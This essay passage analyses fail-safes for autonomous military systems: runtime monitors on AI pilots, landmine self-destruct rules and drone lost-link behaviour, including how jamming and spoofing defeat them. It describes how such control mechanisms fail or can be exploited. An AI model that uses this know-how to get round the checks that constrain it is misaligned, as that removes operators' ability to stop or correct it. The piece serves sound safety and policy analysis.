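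Sensor errors affect the monitor as well as the AI. If a collision monitor uses a noisy estimate of the other aircraft's position, its designers have to either widen the buffer, which causes more false stops, or accept more missed stops. An enemy who can deceive the sensor can exploit either choice. The tests so far provide little evidence about such deception, because nobody was trying to trick the aircraft.

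Alongside Have Heat, the Air Force ran Have Holidays, which tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set, according to its *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). The announcement gives no results for the rules. Lockheed Martin says it integrated the Have Heat agents and tested them on the ground in three months, while Auto GCAS took decades. If the AI improves this much faster than the software that limits it, commanders may be tempted to field it with less thoroughly tested limits.

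All X-62A test flights carry a safety pilot, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. In the missile-evasion tests described in SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*, pilots took off themselves, handed control to the AI with a tablet computer and stood by to take it back.

This arrangement will not carry over to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force expected to field more than a thousand of them within a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. No pilot will be aboard to take over, so the software that keeps the aircraft in the air must keep working when the mission software stops.

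The YFQ-42A jet keeps its flight control system separate from its mission software. General Atomics builds the aircraft and its flight control system, while Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of RTX, supplied the mission software for a test in February 2026. The two systems connect through a standard government-owned interface. *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (General Atomics, 2026) describes how an operator on the ground switched on the autonomy mode from a console and sent the aircraft commands for more than four hours. In 2025, General Atomics' older MQ-20 drone switched in mid-flight between AI pilots from two suppliers.

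Because the mission software is separate from the flight control system, it can be deactivated while the aircraft keeps flying. The aircraft might fly in a level circle, since a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. The flight control system could also reject dangerous commands from the mission software. Neither General Atomics nor RTX (2026) has said whether the YFQ-42A's flight control system does this, or whether anyone had to overrule the mission software during the test. A standard interface only guarantees that the two programs can exchange data, so the government would have to require that protection separately.

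Limits can also conflict. Suppose a drone is about to hit a hillside and cross a forbidden border. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that, like a human pilot, deals with the most critical danger first, so the drone might clear the hill by flying over the border. Software that considers both limits together could look for a manoeuvre that respects both, but it costs much more and takes longer to build. In peacetime an accidental border crossing might matter more than the loss of a drone, and commanders, not programmers, should set that priority.

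An enemy can also exploit a predictable backup. A fighter pilot who knows that a drone always levels its wings and pulls up near the ground could chase it downwards and wait for the manoeuvre. F-16 pilots can shrink the system's buffers or switch it off. An uncrewed aircraft would need either a remote operator with the same authority or several recovery manoeuvres to choose from.

### What the monitor cannot judge

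The limits in these tests are on quantities an aircraft can measure, such as height, g-force and position. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. The monitor can calculate the distance and check that it is no less than the minimum. It has no similar measurement of whether a target is an enemy. Designers could require a probability above 95% that the target is hostile, but that probability would come from a classifier, which is the sort of software the monitor is meant to check.

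A monitor could detect some mistakes about targets from physical measurements, such as the speed of the F/A-18 that Patriot mistook for a ballistic missile. But it could not distinguish a friendly F-16 from a stolen one, or an attacking fighter from one trying to surrender.

The method also needs a safe state to return to. Before an AI pilot fires, the monitor can always block the shot, although the aircraft may be lost if the target really is an enemy. The monitor could therefore enforce a rule against firing without a person's approval as firmly as a height limit. After launch, the aircraft cannot bring the missile back, so there is no safe state unless the missile itself can break off its attack. The last reliable check on the target has to come before launch, from a person or from a sensor that the AI pilot does not depend on.

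## Landmines: a treaty that requires automatic deactivation

Unlike a missile, which is in the air for seconds or minutes, a landmine can stay dangerous for decades after the soldiers who laid it have left. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, therefore requires many landmines to stop working by themselves. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states later began talks on autonomous weapons. The mines contain no AI, but the protocol limits how often their automatic deactivation may fail. Neither the Pentagon's principle nor NATO's sets such a limit.

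### Which mines must stop themselves

The protocol covers mines on land, including beaches and river crossings. Its strictest rules apply to anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person approaches or touches them.

| Type of mine | Automatic stop |
|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, fired or dropped from a distance | Required, with numerical limits |
| Anti-personnel, laid by hand outside a guarded area | Required, with the same limits |
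| Anti-personnel, laid by hand in a guarded area | Not required |
| Anti-vehicle, fired or dropped from a distance | Required "to the extent feasible", with no numbers |
| Anti-vehicle, laid by hand | Not required |

A guarded area must have a marked perimeter, fencing or similar protection, and soldiers monitoring it. The army must clear the mines before it leaves, or hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties. The protocol therefore allows constant human supervision instead of an automatic stop.

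The automatic stop combines a self-destruction mechanism, which destroys the mine, with self-deactivation, which makes the mine inoperable by using up a component it needs, such as a battery. Self-deactivation is simpler because nothing has to happen at the right moment, but it leaves behind an object full of explosive that looks just like a live mine. Self-destruction has the better safe state because it leaves nothing to clear.

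*Military Operations* (2002), a review of American mines in the 1991 Gulf War by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how American self-destructing mines work. A scatterable mine arms itself after landing and tests its own circuits, and about 0.5% of mines fail the test and self-destruct immediately. Most types are set to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Mines begin self-destructing at 80% of the set time, so a 4-hour minefield starts to thin out after 3 hours and 12 minutes. An enemy who knows the setting can wait for the mines to expire, but cannot make them expire sooner by jamming or faking a signal, because the timer does not depend on one.

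### Why two mechanisms may not be enough

Under the protocol's technical annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still function as mines after 120 days. States could defer compliance for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect, but that period ended long ago.

If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable nearly all of them:

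10% × backup's failure rate ≤ 0.1%, so the backup may fail at most 1% of the time

Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could still be live after 30 days and 10 after 120 days. If only 2% of mines failed to self-destruct, the backup could fail in 5% of those and still meet the 120-day limit.

This calculation assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently. Suppose instead that one faulty circuit both stops the timer and keeps the battery from draining. The backup still fails in 1% of mines, or 100 out of 10,000, but all 100 have also failed to self-destruct, so they stay live. That is ten times the limit. A manufacturer who tested each mechanism separately would measure the same 10% and 1% and wrongly conclude that the mines complied. The annex limits the combined failure rate, so the manufacturer has to test the mechanisms together.

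A shared cause of failure can also make a mine safe. If the battery dies early, the timer probably stops, but the mine stops working too. The dangerous faults are those that disable both self-destruction and self-deactivation but leave the fuze working. GAO reports that all American mines since 1970 have used the same design for both mechanisms, so a flaw of this kind could affect every type.

### Why a human stop was not the answer

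A person may have decades to deactivate a mine, but nobody is watching it, so nobody notices when a farmer starts ploughing the field. The army that laid it may have left or lost its maps. According to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026), at least 58 states and territories remain contaminated, some with mines from the world wars.

The guarded minefield has a similar weakness. The protocol excuses an army from fencing, monitoring and clearing its mines if enemy action forces it out of the area. Human supervision can therefore end when an army is forced out, while a timer keeps running regardless of who controls the area.

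Recording minefields does not replace supervising them, because the records may never be made. According to an Army report quoted by GAO, the Air Force flew more than 35 missions in the Gulf War to drop Gator, a system that scatters anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, without reporting or recording the missions. American ground units then manoeuvred through Gator minefields that they did not know existed.

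After that war, Army officials wanted mines that soldiers could switch on and off remotely. This form of human disengagement would let friendly troops pass through a minefield. But it would work only while somebody had the transmitter and remembered the minefield, and an enemy might learn to send the signal.

### How often the mines failed

The Pentagon told GAO that its mines self-destruct 99.99% of the time and that their self-deactivation feature is more than 99.999% reliable, but other figures in GAO's review are much less reassuring.

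| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proving-ground tests over 14 years | Live mines left after tests of almost 67,000 | None |
| Army field manual, 1998 | Scatterable mines that fail to self-destruct as intended | 2–5% |
| Test of the Volcano mine system | Failures of any kind among 564 mines | 66 (12%), including 1 dud that could explode |
| Army study, 2000 | Duds among RAAM, an artillery-fired anti-tank mine | Over 7% with short timers, over 10% with long ones |
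| Clearance of one sector of Kuwait | Duds found, as a share of all mines US forces reported using | 1,977 of about 118,000 (1.7%) |

The proving-ground result is impressive, but 67,000 tests are too few to confirm the Pentagon's strongest claim. In 2020, officials put the chance that a mine would stay active past its set time at 6 in 1 million (The Washington Times, 2020). If the true rate were 45 in a million, a series of 67,000 tests would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding no live mines. Confirming a rate of 6 in a million with 95% confidence would take about 500,000 tests without a failure.

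Battlefields are also harsher than test sites. Army manuals warn that scatterable mines are less reliable in sand, snow and vegetation, on slopes and on hard surfaces, and that 5% to 15% come to rest on their edges. All the mines in a minefield may lie in the same sand or snow, so they may fail for the same reason.

At the Pentagon's claimed rate, the 118,000 mines that US forces reported using should have left about 12 duds. Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), a contractor that Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors, reported finding 1,977 duds. The Pentagon replied that CMS's data was unreliable and that GAO had confused landmines with other unexploded ordnance. The Pentagon's best example was that CMS reported 746 RAAM duds, although American forces had fired only 432 RAAM mines during the war.

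The Pentagon was right that this count and its own firing records cannot both be correct. But excluding all 746 RAAM duds still leaves 1,231, about 100 times the expected number. GAO noted that the Pentagon had offered no alternative data and had used the contractor's figures in its own study of clearance costs. The Pentagon's project manager for mines had also visited the operation and judged its records accurate. Some military experts suggested that US forces might have used many more mines than they reported. But at a failure rate of 0.01%, they would have had to use almost 20 million mines to leave 1,977 duds, more than the entire American stockpile at the time.

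The evidence from Kuwait therefore makes the 99.99% claim hard to believe for desert combat. It does not show that the mines would have breached the protocol, which did not yet exist. Even 1.7% is far below the 10% allowed to miss the 30-day deadline, although counting mines in other sectors or under the sand would raise the figure. Whether more than 1 in 1,000 still worked after 120 days depends on how many of the duds would have exploded under a footstep or a vehicle, and some had probably never armed.

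Duds that no longer work as mines can still kill. Former CMS staff told GAO that they thought some Gator duds had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. In one test, an anti-tank mine did not explode when triggered but activated when somebody picked it up and shook it. The protocol's 1-in-1,000 limit covers only those that still function "as a mine", so it may exclude some of these dangerous duds.

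### The case for a complete ban

A timer limits how long a mine is dangerous, but a mine set to deactivate in two weeks still explodes if a child steps on it tomorrow. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, objects that mines "cannot distinguish between civilian or combatant". This objection led many governments to regard the protocol as inadequate. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and acquisition of anti-personnel mines, with or without timers.

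The United States did not join. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) argues that mines help American forces slow an enemy and steer it into areas where they can concentrate their fire, with fewer soldiers and munitions. It adds that mines which reliably self-destruct and self-deactivate do not pose a long-term hazard. The White House said the same year that restrictions on anti-personnel mines could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage".

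A rough calculation shows what each side gets right. Suppose a mine without a timer stays live for 20 years, or 7,300 days. Suppose also that a group of mines only just meets the protocol's limits: all are live for 30 days, 10% until day 120, and 0.1% for the full 20 years. The average mine is then live for:

30 + (10% × 90) + (0.1% × 7,180) ≈ 46 days

That is about 1/160 of the figure for a mine without a timer. If a shared fault kept 1% of the mines live instead of 0.1%, the average would rise to 111 days. The American argument is therefore strong if the mechanisms work, but it depends heavily on their reliability. Even perfect mechanisms would not remove the danger of the first 30 days, when civilians may be fleeing through the area.

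The choice between a timer and a ban therefore depends on how many civilians are nearby while the mines are active, and on how useful the mines are militarily. A timer is a better safeguard on an empty border strip than beside a village. The evidence of military benefit is mixed. GAO received no evidence that American mines in the Gulf War had killed enemy soldiers, destroyed equipment or restricted movement. The Pentagon objected that one war was too narrow a basis for judging mines. Polish politicians cite the war in Ukraine. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a member of Poland's parliament, says almost three million anti-personnel mines significantly delayed the Russian invasion there.

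A ban is also easier to verify, because inspectors would have to check only whether a country owns anti-personnel mines, not whether more than 1 in 1,000 will still work after four months.

### American policy and the mines in Iran

American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed repeatedly. The Obama administration barred them outside the Korean Peninsula, Trump lifted that restriction in January 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Biden later agreed to send such mines to Ukraine anyway. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled Biden's policy and ordered a new one within 90 days.

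The Pentagon's interim policy (Department of War, 2025) has no geographic limits and lets regional commanders authorise mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. It still requires every mine to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days, with self-deactivation as a backup. This includes anti-vehicle mines and mines in guarded areas, which the protocol treats more leniently. But the policy adds no maximum failure rate, so it doesn't limit how many anti-vehicle mines may fail to self-destruct on time.

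Another clause allows the services to acquire systems that a person can activate remotely and deactivate "when the threat subsides". It begins "Notwithstanding the policy set forth above", which could exempt these systems from the rule on timers. Exempting them would be a mistake, because a remote switch, unlike a timer, fails if its operators are killed or driven out. For anti-personnel mines outside guarded areas, the protocol would still require automatic deactivation.

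In March 2026, images from southern Iran appeared to show American Gator mines. 45eNord.ca's *Les États-Unis lâchent-ils des mines pour arrêter les lanceurs de missiles iraniens ?* (2026) reports that Bellingcat, an open-source research group, located some in a village near Shiraz, about two kilometres from the entrance to a suspected missile base. US Central Command declined to say whether it had used them. The article argues that mining the area would make military sense because Iran was moving missile launchers in and out of underground bases.

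The mines in the images were anti-vehicle mines, so neither the protocol's numerical limits nor the Ottawa Convention's ban would apply to them. Common Dreams reports in *'Heinous Weapons'* that one exploded and killed a man who had picked it up near his car. If its timer was still running, the mine worked as designed, and a perfect automatic stop would not have saved him. A warning might have saved him, and the protocol requires one for remotely delivered mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. In a letter to Hegseth, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked whether American forces had given any warnings. It also asked what the current landmine policy was, a month after the new policy was due.

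### Leaving the Ottawa Convention

Five countries near Russia have become the first to leave the Ottawa Convention. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left at the end of 2025, Finland left in January 2026, and Poland's withdrawal would take effect on 20 February. Ukraine remains a party but claims to have suspended its obligations until the war ends. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts reject this claim because the convention does not permit suspension.

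Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that about 162 countries remain in the convention and that Lebanon joined in 2026. It also cites the latest count by the Landmine Monitor, a research group that campaigns for the ban. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Civilians made up 84% of the victims whose status was known. The count does not show how many of these casualties a working deactivation timer would have prevented.

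A country that leaves the Ottawa Convention but remains bound by Amended Protocol II may use anti-personnel mines again within the protocol's limits. Poland wants mines for its borders with Russia and Belarus. If soldiers lay them by hand in a fenced, guarded strip, the mines need no timer, and safety depends on the fence and the guards. An invasion could remove both, and under the protocol Poland would not have to restore them until it regained the area. Poland is also looking for systems that lay mines by drone. The protocol counts any mine dropped from an aircraft as remotely delivered, so those mines would probably need both automatic mechanisms, even inside the fence.

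## Drones and uncrewed boats: automatic responses to a lost link

Most drones and uncrewed boats depend on a radio or satellite link to an operator. If the link fails, the operator can no longer stop the machine, and it follows the "lost-link behaviour" that its designers or mission planners programmed. This usually amounts to an automatic stop, but the lost link triggers it whether or not the machine is misbehaving. A drone that is working perfectly may abandon its mission because an antenna on the ground has broken or an enemy is jamming the link with radio noise.

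### Choosing a response to silence

A drone can detect a lost link by timing how long it has gone without a message from its control station. Designers decide how long the drone should wait and what it should do next. The Register (2010) describes lost links as routine and seldom serious.

| Response | Safe if | Unsafe if |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The drone knows where it is and has enough fuel | Its position data are false, or an enemy follows it home |
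| Loiter, usually by circling | The link soon recovers | Fuel runs out, or enemy air defences are near |
| Land | The ground below is empty and in friendly hands | There are people or enemy troops below |
| Idle | A boat is in open water and others know it has stopped | It drifts into traffic or towards an enemy coast |
| Self-destruct | Nobody is nearby | Something sets it off by mistake |
| Carry on | The last orders still make sense | The situation has changed and nobody can recall the drone |

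How long a drone waits before responding to a lost link matters as much as the response itself. Suppose a drone's link drops five times per mission, for 10 seconds on average, and the chance that a gap lasts longer than T seconds is e^(−T/10). If the drone heads home after 30 seconds without a link, it abandons about 23% of its missions because of gaps that would have ended by themselves. Waiting 60 seconds cuts this to about 1%, but a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 3 km in that time, and nobody can stop it while the link is down.

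Circling during the wait avoids most of this problem, because the drone stays close to where its operator last had control. A sensible sequence for many aircraft is therefore to circle first, then fly home, and land at a chosen empty spot if home is out of reach. Circling uses fuel the drone may need for the return, so planners also have to limit it.

Self-destruction keeps a drone out of enemy hands, but it cannot be undone if triggered by mistake. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot relays a Pentagon test report in which a wire from an operator's headset pressed the spacebar and set off a drone's self-destruct mechanism. The blog expresses doubt that a single button could have done this, and it is a weak source for the details.

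### Boats that stopped in the wrong place

In a May 2025 exercise, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a potential hazard to other vessels. Military personnel worked through the night to tow them ashore, finishing at 9 a.m. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled.

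The trigger was apparently a software fault, not a broken radio link, but the effect was much the same because the boats no longer accepted orders. Idling is a reasonable safe state for one boat in open water, but it worked badly here because many boats stopped at once among other vessels. If each of the 30 boats had an independent 2% chance of stopping, the chance of a dozen stopping the same night would be less than one in a trillion, so they almost certainly shared a cause. Testing each boat's fail-safe separately would not have revealed the problem of clearing a stalled fleet out of the way.

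The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Four sailors were much more critical in a follow-up report, accusing Anduril of misguiding the military and warning of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. Anduril replied that large exercises combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for faults to surface. It said engineers fixed this one before testing resumed, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Both sides could be right, since finding a fault in a test is useful only if the test is safe.

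During a Navy test off California in July, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its starboard side and vaulted over the deck, according to a Reuters investigation in Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat from the video as a Saronic Corsair and the other as a BlackSea Technologies GARC. The GARC appeared to continue on its course afterwards.

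The problem was both that one boat stalled and that nothing turned the GARC away or stopped it in time. An idle boat needs to alert nearby boats that it has stopped, and they need to slow down or keep clear. Otherwise, one boat's fail-safe depends on the obstacle detection of every other boat, and those boats may come from different manufacturers.

### The towed boat that started by itself

On 23 June, a month before the collision, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine started. The drone capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. The Navy called an immediate safety stand-down. Its spokesperson attributed the accident to "an inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person had sent it or a malfunction had caused it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned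 vessel flipped a support boat*.

Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), says that an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that remotely disabled a safety lock. The lock was meant to keep the drone, a GARC running software from the defence contractor L3Harris, out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the drone was supposed to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was tied to a towboat that was presumably much closer, so it could not move far enough away. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side.

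A spacing rule that prevents collisions in open water therefore made the drone boat dangerous under tow. Idling would have been much safer, but the software apparently did not check for a tow line. The captain knew what was going wrong but could not take control of the drone. Another captain steered his boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat picked him up. The incident lasted three minutes, which might have been long enough for someone to stop the drone if the towboat had had a stop switch.

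The remedy was a physical button on the drones that blocks accidental commands of this kind, along with a prominent display of each boat's mode. The button makes sense because a mistyped remote message cannot press it, but it doesn't help if a boat starts to behave incorrectly 100 km from shore, where nobody can reach the button. L3Harris said that the operator was not its employee and that its software had proven able to control many kinds of uncrewed craft.

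Reuters' source blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million without explaining why. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

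### After the trials

The Navy slowed down only briefly. Defense Daily's *Navy Looks To Cancel Orca XLUUV And GARC USV Programs* described a draft plan that would have cancelled the GARC for underperformance and moved its funding to other uncrewed craft, and Marine Technology Magazine (2026) reported the same proposal in January. In June 2026 a Corsair helped recover two Americans after an Army helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and in July three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. US Central Command called the July strike the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026).

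Combat use shows that the boats can be useful, but it is poor evidence that their fail-safes work, because fail-safes matter when something goes wrong and the three attacking boats succeeded. Idling is also a worse safe state for an armed boat near an enemy port than for an unarmed one off California, since it leaves explosives adrift and gives the enemy a chance to capture the boat.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for a failure. The 2025 trials involved boats from one company, software from another, a Pentagon buyer and Navy testers. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that the Navy had developed such systems for decades with "limited success" in turning them into acquisition programmes, and that unclear responsibilities were causing confusion. In August 2026 the Navy removed the head of its drone programme after eight months. In its memo on the reorganisation, quoted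 in Navy Times' *Navy removes the head of its drone program* (2026), the Navy blamed years of fragmented practices that had "dispersed accountability". A single office could at least require every supplier's boat to respond to a lost link in a way that the other boats are programmed to expect.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Maryland, the Navy lost its link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds (1,430 kg). The helicopter was supposed to return to the airfield automatically if the link was lost. "That did not happen as planned," a Navy spokesman said, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, it flew 23 miles (37 km) north-northwest, into the restricted airspace around Washington.

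The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station and landed the helicopter safely. DefenceTalk reports that they took 20 minutes, by which time the military was about to send F-16s to intercept it. The New York Times, cited in IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course*, put the time at 30 minutes.

The Navy blamed a software flaw, but accounts of the flaw differ. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) says that the flaw caused the loss of contact and that the helicopter was programmed to circle. According to the Navy's statement in FlightGlobal, an anomaly let the aircraft depart from its programmed response, which was to return to base. If the same flaw both cut the link and blocked the return, it resembles the faulty circuit that could disable both of a landmine's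 mechanisms. A test that cut the link artificially, for example by switching off a transmitter, might never reveal such a flaw, because the software would still be working properly when the return began.

The failed automatic stop did no harm because people had time to try a second control station. The Navy said the helicopter never came within 40 miles (64 km) of the capital. If it covered its 23 miles in the 20 to 30 minutes it was out of control, it would have needed another 35 to 50 minutes at that speed to reach the city. A Patriot crew with ten seconds to act would not have had time to try a second station.

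The last resort was to shoot the drone down. Admiral James Winnefeld, who led the command responsible for North American air defence, asked whether to let it run out of fuel and hope it crashed in "a farmer's field", or to shoot at it and risk dropping the wreckage on a populated area. He said the military was "not close" to shooting. The Air Force had already brought down one of its own MQ-9 Reaper drones in Afghanistan in September 2009. People can intercept a drone without a link to it, but they need an armed aircraft within reach and somewhere safe for the wreckage to fall.

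### Jamming and false positions

An enemy who knows a drone's lost-link rule can jam the link on purpose to trigger the response. If drones return to base when they lose contact, the enemy can defend a town by jamming them all and sending them home. If a drone lands, the enemy can collect it, and if it circles, it becomes an easy target for anti-aircraft gunners. Jamming doesn't require the enemy to forge a command or break any code, as sending a false self-destruct order would.

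The harm builds up quickly when a whole force follows the same rule. Suppose 50 reconnaissance drones turn back whenever they lose their link, and each has a 2% chance per mission of losing it by accident. On average, one drone turns back needlessly each time all 50 fly, which is tolerable. But a jammer that covers their route can turn back all 50. The accidental rate is almost no guide to the wartime rate, so a threshold that designers tested in peacetime may be far too sensitive in war.

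Spoofing can steer a drone as well as stop it. A drone that is flying home by satellite navigation keeps going until its calculated position matches its base. If an enemy shifts the calculated position by a constant amount, the drone comes down somewhere else:

actual landing point = base − (false position − true position)

To bring the drone down 50 km west of its base, the enemy has to feed it false positions 50 km east of its true ones. The drone then carries out its return correctly but lands in the wrong place. False positions can also make an autonomous weapon break off a valid attack by indicating that it has left its permitted area.

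In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone operating from Afghanistan, and it claims to have done so by combining jamming and spoofing. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. He said the drone's underside was damaged because the landing site and the home base differed slightly in altitude. American officials attributed the loss to a malfunction.

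Iran displayed the aircraft, so the capture is certain, but the method remains in dispute. The engineer's account fits the way a return-to-base rule works. Its serious weakness is that military receivers normally use encrypted satellite signals, which are very hard to counterfeit. Jamming those signals might have made the receiver switch to unencrypted civilian ones, but nobody outside the two governments can check whether the RQ-170 would have accepted them. In June 2012 researchers from the University of Texas misled a small helicopter drone with false civilian signals at a test range in New Mexico. This showed that spoofing works against an unprotected drone, but not that Iran had spoofed a stealth aircraft.

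Iran's later claims are a reason for caution. In September 2026 it released a video that purported to show an American Saildrone boat burning near the Strait of Hormuz, and US officials replied that all their Saildrones were accounted for. But *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026) also reports that Iran did capture an underwater drone, an Anduril Dive-LD, on 8 September. A US Navy spokesman called it a defective older model that neither collected sensitive data nor carried classified sonar or radar equipment. If a drone breaks down near an enemy coast, the enemy may get its design as well as the drone itself, and any assessment of the harm from false stops should include this loss.

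Inertial sensors offer a partial defence against spoofing because they do not rely on outside signals. If the error in their position estimate grows by at most 2 km per hour, after two hours a drone should reject any satellite position more than 4 km from the inertial one. The enemy could then move the landing point by only about 4 km. This works only if the software does not keep correcting the inertial estimate with satellite data, since that would let the enemy shift both estimates together. Designers also have to decide what the drone does after it rejects its satellite data. If it lands, an enemy can bring it down with a false signal so crude that the drone is sure to detect it.

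### Finishing the attack without a link

The war in Ukraine has made jamming an everyday problem. Anduril acknowledged that its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war, when electronic warfare left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10% to 15%, or about one hit for every seven to ten drones. The figure comes from Anduril's explanation of its own products' poor performance, and jamming may not have caused every miss.

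Ukrainian forces also use spoofing against Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones, some of which have veered off course into Belarus or back to Russia. Many of these drones fly a programmed route with no operator watching, so there is no link to jam. Continuing without a link therefore protects an attack from jamming but not from spoofing. A diverted drone still carries its warhead, and neither side can be sure where it will come down.

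To keep operators in control despite jamming, both armies fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre. Radio jamming does not affect the signal in the fibre, so the operator can break off the attack until the last moment. However, the fibre's length limits the drone's range, and the fibre can snag or break, so designers must still decide what the drone does when it loses its link.

The other response is to let the drone finish the attack alone. The operator picks a target on a video screen, and software locks on and steers the drone over the last stretch, where low altitude and nearby jammers often cut the signal. After the lock, the drone resembles a missile that nobody can recall, but the software only has to follow the operator's target and does not decide what to attack. The operators of the Russian drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia chose only the direction, and its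 AI chose the specific target. If the link is lost during that kind of attack, the operators lose their only chance to correct a bad choice by the AI.

### Why neither rule is enough

If a drone is set to stop its attack when it loses its link, an enemy can defeat it by jamming. If it is set to continue, its operator cannot recall it once the link is jammed. Which setting is worse depends on how often operators would have called off the attack.

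Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attack drones each fly for ten minutes towards an approved target. In 5 cases something changes during the flight, such as an ambulance arriving, and an operator with a working link would call off the attack. The enemy jams all 100 links from the start. If the drones carry on, all 100 strike. If they stop, the attacker avoids 5 bad strikes but loses 95 sound ones. Stopping is right only if a bad strike is more than 19 times as bad as losing a sound one. Many commanders and most lawyers would probably put the ratio well above 19 when the bad strike hits an ambulance, and well below 19 when it only wastes a drone on an empty trench.

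Limiting how long a drone may fly without a link affects this calculation. If the changes are spread evenly over the ten minutes, the chance of one in the last 25 seconds is about 0.2%. A drone that loses contact then should carry on unless a bad strike is almost 500 times as bad as a lost attack. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 500 metres in 25 seconds, roughly the distance that locked-on guidance has to cover if the jammer is near the target. The time limit is therefore a better safeguard than a fixed rule to always stop or always carry on. Like the Pentagon's old rule on lost communications, it lets the weapon finish an approved attack but not start a new one.

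An enemy with a longer-range jammer can still defeat the time limit by cutting the link two minutes before impact, and the attacker will then be tempted to raise the limit to two minutes. Each increase lets the weapon strike on an older approval from its operator. A military truck approved as a target two minutes ago may now be parked beside a clinic, and software that tracks the truck correctly will not detect that change.

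The lost-link rule also affects how much an enemy gains by jamming. Jamming helps the defender if drones stop when they lose the link, but if they carry on, it may only remove the operator who could have spared a civilian, so the defender has little reason to do it. This is an argument for letting some drones carry on, but not a strong one, because the same jammer usually works against many kinds of drone and the defender is unlikely to switch it off for a few.

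### Keeping the link alive

The US Navy's plan for uncrewed ships relies partly on a stronger link. Gassler and Trinque (2026), in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, told the Senate that crewed ships would "assure command and control" of uncrewed systems under the most challenging combat conditions. Being close helps because a radio signal in open space weakens with the square of the distance. A drone boat 10 km from a ship receives a signal 100 times as strong as it would from the same transmitter 100 km away, so a jammer has to be 100 times as powerful to have the same effect. In October 2026 the prototype vessel Seahawk deployed with an American carrier strike group, the first uncrewed craft too large to stow on a ship to do so, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*.

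The drawback is that the crewed ship has to come within 10 km of the boats. On missions like the Bandar Abbas strike, this might bring the ship within range of the weapons that uncrewed boats are mainly meant to keep people away from. The Navy will therefore still need a rule for boats that lose contact.

The "Delegated Autonomy Levels" in the Navy's *Fighting Instructions* of February 2026 would be a natural place to set rules for a lost link. According to Military Times, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, plans to use these levels to determine how much a crewed or uncrewed unit may do on its own, based partly on how well it can sense the battle around it and act before headquarters sends orders. A level could state, for each mission, how long a boat may continue without contact, which approved targets it may still attack, and where it should go when the time runs out.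 Commanders would have to change those settings before each mission, because an enemy who watches a few boats respond to jamming will learn the rule.

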